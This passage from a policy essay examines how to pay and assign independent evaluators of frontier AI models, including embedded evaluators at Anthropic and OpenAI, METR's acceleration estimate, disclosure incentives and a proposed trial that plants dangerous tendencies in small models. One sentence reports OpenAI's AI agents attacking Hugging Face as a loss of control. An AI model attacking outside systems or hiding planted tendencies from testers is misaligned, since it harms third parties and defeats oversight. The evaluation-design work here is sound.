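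The vigilant incentive is weaker in the other two rows. If companies are always safe, a lax evaluator collects the payment for doing nothing, so evaluators may grow complacent. If companies are never safe, careful evaluators lose money because they often miss one of the two competing companies they oversee. The payment would have to exceed 2.8 units to make up for this, compared with 1.7 for a bounty. Bounties therefore have some appeal where unsafe behaviour is common. In simulations with 50 evaluators and 50 companies, many but not all evaluators became careful under the vigilant incentive.

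Bova and colleagues do not recommend making the payment as large as possible, because a very large payment keeps evaluators strict even when the risk is low and slows down worthwhile development. They would accept that slowdown if unsafe models do great harm to outsiders.

The government also has to find out which unsafe companies an evaluator missed. Accidents will reveal some of them, but learning from a catastrophe would be too late. Gujarat's repeated measurements suggest a better way, which is to have another team retest a random sample of the models that passed.

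### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Frontier developers still choose who evaluates them. In September 2026, Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with access like an employee's, and Altman promised them "employee-like access" at OpenAI.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun work. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that the team's six members can see roughly what the company's own risk assessors see, except customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models. OpenAI followed in November with a similar arrangement involving four organisations. Two of them, Apollo Research and Transluce, describe their terms in some detail in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

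| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Access | Close to that of the company's risk assessors | Selected models, training data and staff | A few models, selected tests and records |
| Limits on publication | Narrow redactions, which METR can criticise in public | Redactions, and limits on using what staff say | Redactions, and no results on models used only inside OpenAI |

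Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo Research can publish what it learns from an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides on its requests for more access. However, the full, unredacted findings will go to the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee, which can stop a release.

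Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports criticism from Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees and none can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Limited access may be reasonable for a pilot, but evaluators who see only what the developer selected cannot estimate how much they missed.

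The evaluators also differ in how they are funded. METR and Transluce accept no payment from the developers for this work, though they use computing power the developers provide. Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no settled system exists for funding independent evaluation.

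Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, and admits that the comparison is imperfect. A bank does not choose its examiners, and it cannot end the arrangement if it dislikes their findings.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR published its first findings from this kind of access in November 2026, in a study of whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The study began before the embedded arrangement and was formally separate from it. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent 11 weeks on internal data and held about 15 interviews.

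They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Their main estimate, based on benchmark scores, was 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

That range would matter a great deal if money depended on the result. Suppose a licence required costly safeguards once a developer was progressing at least twice as fast as before. Anthropic would be exempt at 1.9 times, but under a different method it would have to pay for the safeguards. Anthropic's safety policy already contains a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR as saying that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it already.

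The study also shows what outsiders can learn from better access. Anthropic had said in a public report in August that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. In an unpublished version, its central estimate was just under double the pace, and it considered a higher figure plausible, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR judged that the public version understated the acceleration overall, KSL reported in *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

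Readers cannot check most of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made the work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others to speed up too, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Both concerns are legitimate, but a government could not pay out large sums on evidence that only the developer and the evaluator it had invited had seen.

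METR's terms have nevertheless improved. When it evaluated an earlier model for OpenAI, METR warned that the company could legally have blocked conclusions based on non-public information, and that the work was therefore not robust formal oversight. At Anthropic, it could state its main conclusions and say that the company had redacted the evidence. In a May 2026 review, METR also publicly disagreed with Anthropic, finding that the company's report did not adequately support its argument that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low.

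### Why a company may prefer not to know

A developer that has to publish bad results may decide not to look for them. Polinsky and Shavell (2012) studied this in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*. In their model, companies test more when they may keep the results private, because they can advertise good results and stay silent about bad ones. When they must disclose whatever they find, customers learn more from each test but companies run fewer tests, so either rule can be better for society.

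For example, suppose a test costs $10 million and has an 80% chance of a good result and a 20% chance of a bad one. If customers learn the result, a good one adds $20 million to the company's profit and a bad one costs it $80 million. A company that can hide a bad result gains $6 million on average from testing. A company that must disclose either result would lose $10 million on average, so it doesn't test. Customers cannot treat every silent company as dangerous, because some never ran the test.

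Shavell found a stronger case for compulsory disclosure in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (1994). In that paper, sellers who are allowed to stay silent spend too much on acquiring information, because some of it helps them get a better price but is of little use to anyone else. Frontier AI developers instead spend too little, because information about catastrophic risks is useful to many people who will never buy anything from them.

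In theory, strict liability would remove the conflict. A company that pays for all the harm it causes has no reason to hide the risk from customers, so Polinsky and Shavell find that the disclosure rule makes no difference. But this reasoning fails when a disaster costs more than the company owns.

Both models also assume that customers care about the risk. If the danger is to other people, a good test result may not increase sales. In the example, the company allowed to stay silent would then lose $10 million by testing, as the other company does. Letting developers keep bad results secret is therefore unlikely to produce many more tests for catastrophic misuse.

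Lawsuits add to the reluctance, because a developer that expects to be sued may worry that its own tests will provide evidence against it. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has sued OpenAI over an attack by its AI agents on the software company Hugging Face. The state calls the attack one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control.

### Making developers test and report

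The most direct solution is to require developers to run the test as well as disclose the results, so that they can't benefit from not knowing. But a law can require only tests that somebody has already thought of. Developers would still have a reason to avoid new tests, which may be the ones that would find the next danger.

Paying developers to run those extra tests, whatever the result, can encourage them to do so, as paediatric exclusivity does for studies of medicines in children. In the example, a fee of just over $10 million would persuade the company to test and disclose the result. If the danger is to outsiders and a good result brings no extra sales, the fee would have to exceed $26 million.

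Disclosure also works badly if a developer can test repeatedly and report only its best result. An unsafe model with a 30% chance of passing each time has a 97% chance of passing at least once in ten independent attempts. Registration would prevent this. The developer or evaluator would record the plan for each test before running it, including the software, the number of attempts and how to score cheating. A missing result would then be visible, and nobody could choose the scoring rule after seeing the scores.

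The results do not all have to be public. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, propose that developers tell only governments how they train their models. Safety results and reports of near misses would also go to independent experts, and to other developers only if they contribute their own reports. This would reward disclosure without any payment. Officials could also see evidence that a developer has removed from a public report.

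### What a test needs before money can depend on it

Governments could pay for completed tests now, provided that each test has a registered method, a full report and a tester whom the developer did not choose. A test must meet much stricter conditions before a prize or a licence can depend on its result. The regulator has to know how often the test passes unsafe models and fails safe ones, and has to measure this again once developers have money at stake. Testers need tasks that developers have not seen, and evidence that models behave the same way in those tasks as in ordinary work. The result should not change from a pass to a fail under another reasonable set-up.

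The testers need suitable incentives too. The regulator should assign the testers, pay them from a common fund and have another team repeat a random share of their tests. The audit laws in Illinois and California don't require this much, and the evaluators now at Anthropic and OpenAI are there at the companies' invitation.

A trial could show whether a test meets these conditions. Researchers would prepare 400 small models and plant a dangerous tendency in half of them. Teams acting as developers would work on the models before the test. Half the teams, chosen by lot, would earn money if their model passed, and the others would earn a fixed fee. A separate draw would decide whether each team or a central office chose and paid the tester. Because the researchers would know what they had planted, they could check whether a team had removed the tendency or only hidden it.

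Each comparison would have about 100 models with a planted danger on each side. If money reduced the catch rate from 70% to 50%, the drop would be about three times the difference that chance alone would typically produce. At an assumed $200,000 per model, the trial would cost $80 million, less than half of the $167 million reward in the earlier example.

If the catch rate stayed above 85% with money at stake, and no more than 10% of safe models failed, the test could support the licence in the $50 billion example. If the catch rate fell close to the rate at which safe models fail, governments should pay only for completed tests. Even a good result would probably overstate how well the test finds natural dangers, because planted ones may be easier to find and testers can plant only the dangers they have thought of.

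The next stage would therefore use real models. There are too few frontier developers to assign some to each system, but they release models often, so a regulator could randomly assign each release to an evaluator chosen by the developer or one chosen by the regulator. Another team would retest a fifth of the releases without knowing who had chosen the first evaluator. If the developers' evaluators passed more models that later failed the retest, the regulator would have the same kind of evidence for AI that Gujarat has for its factories.
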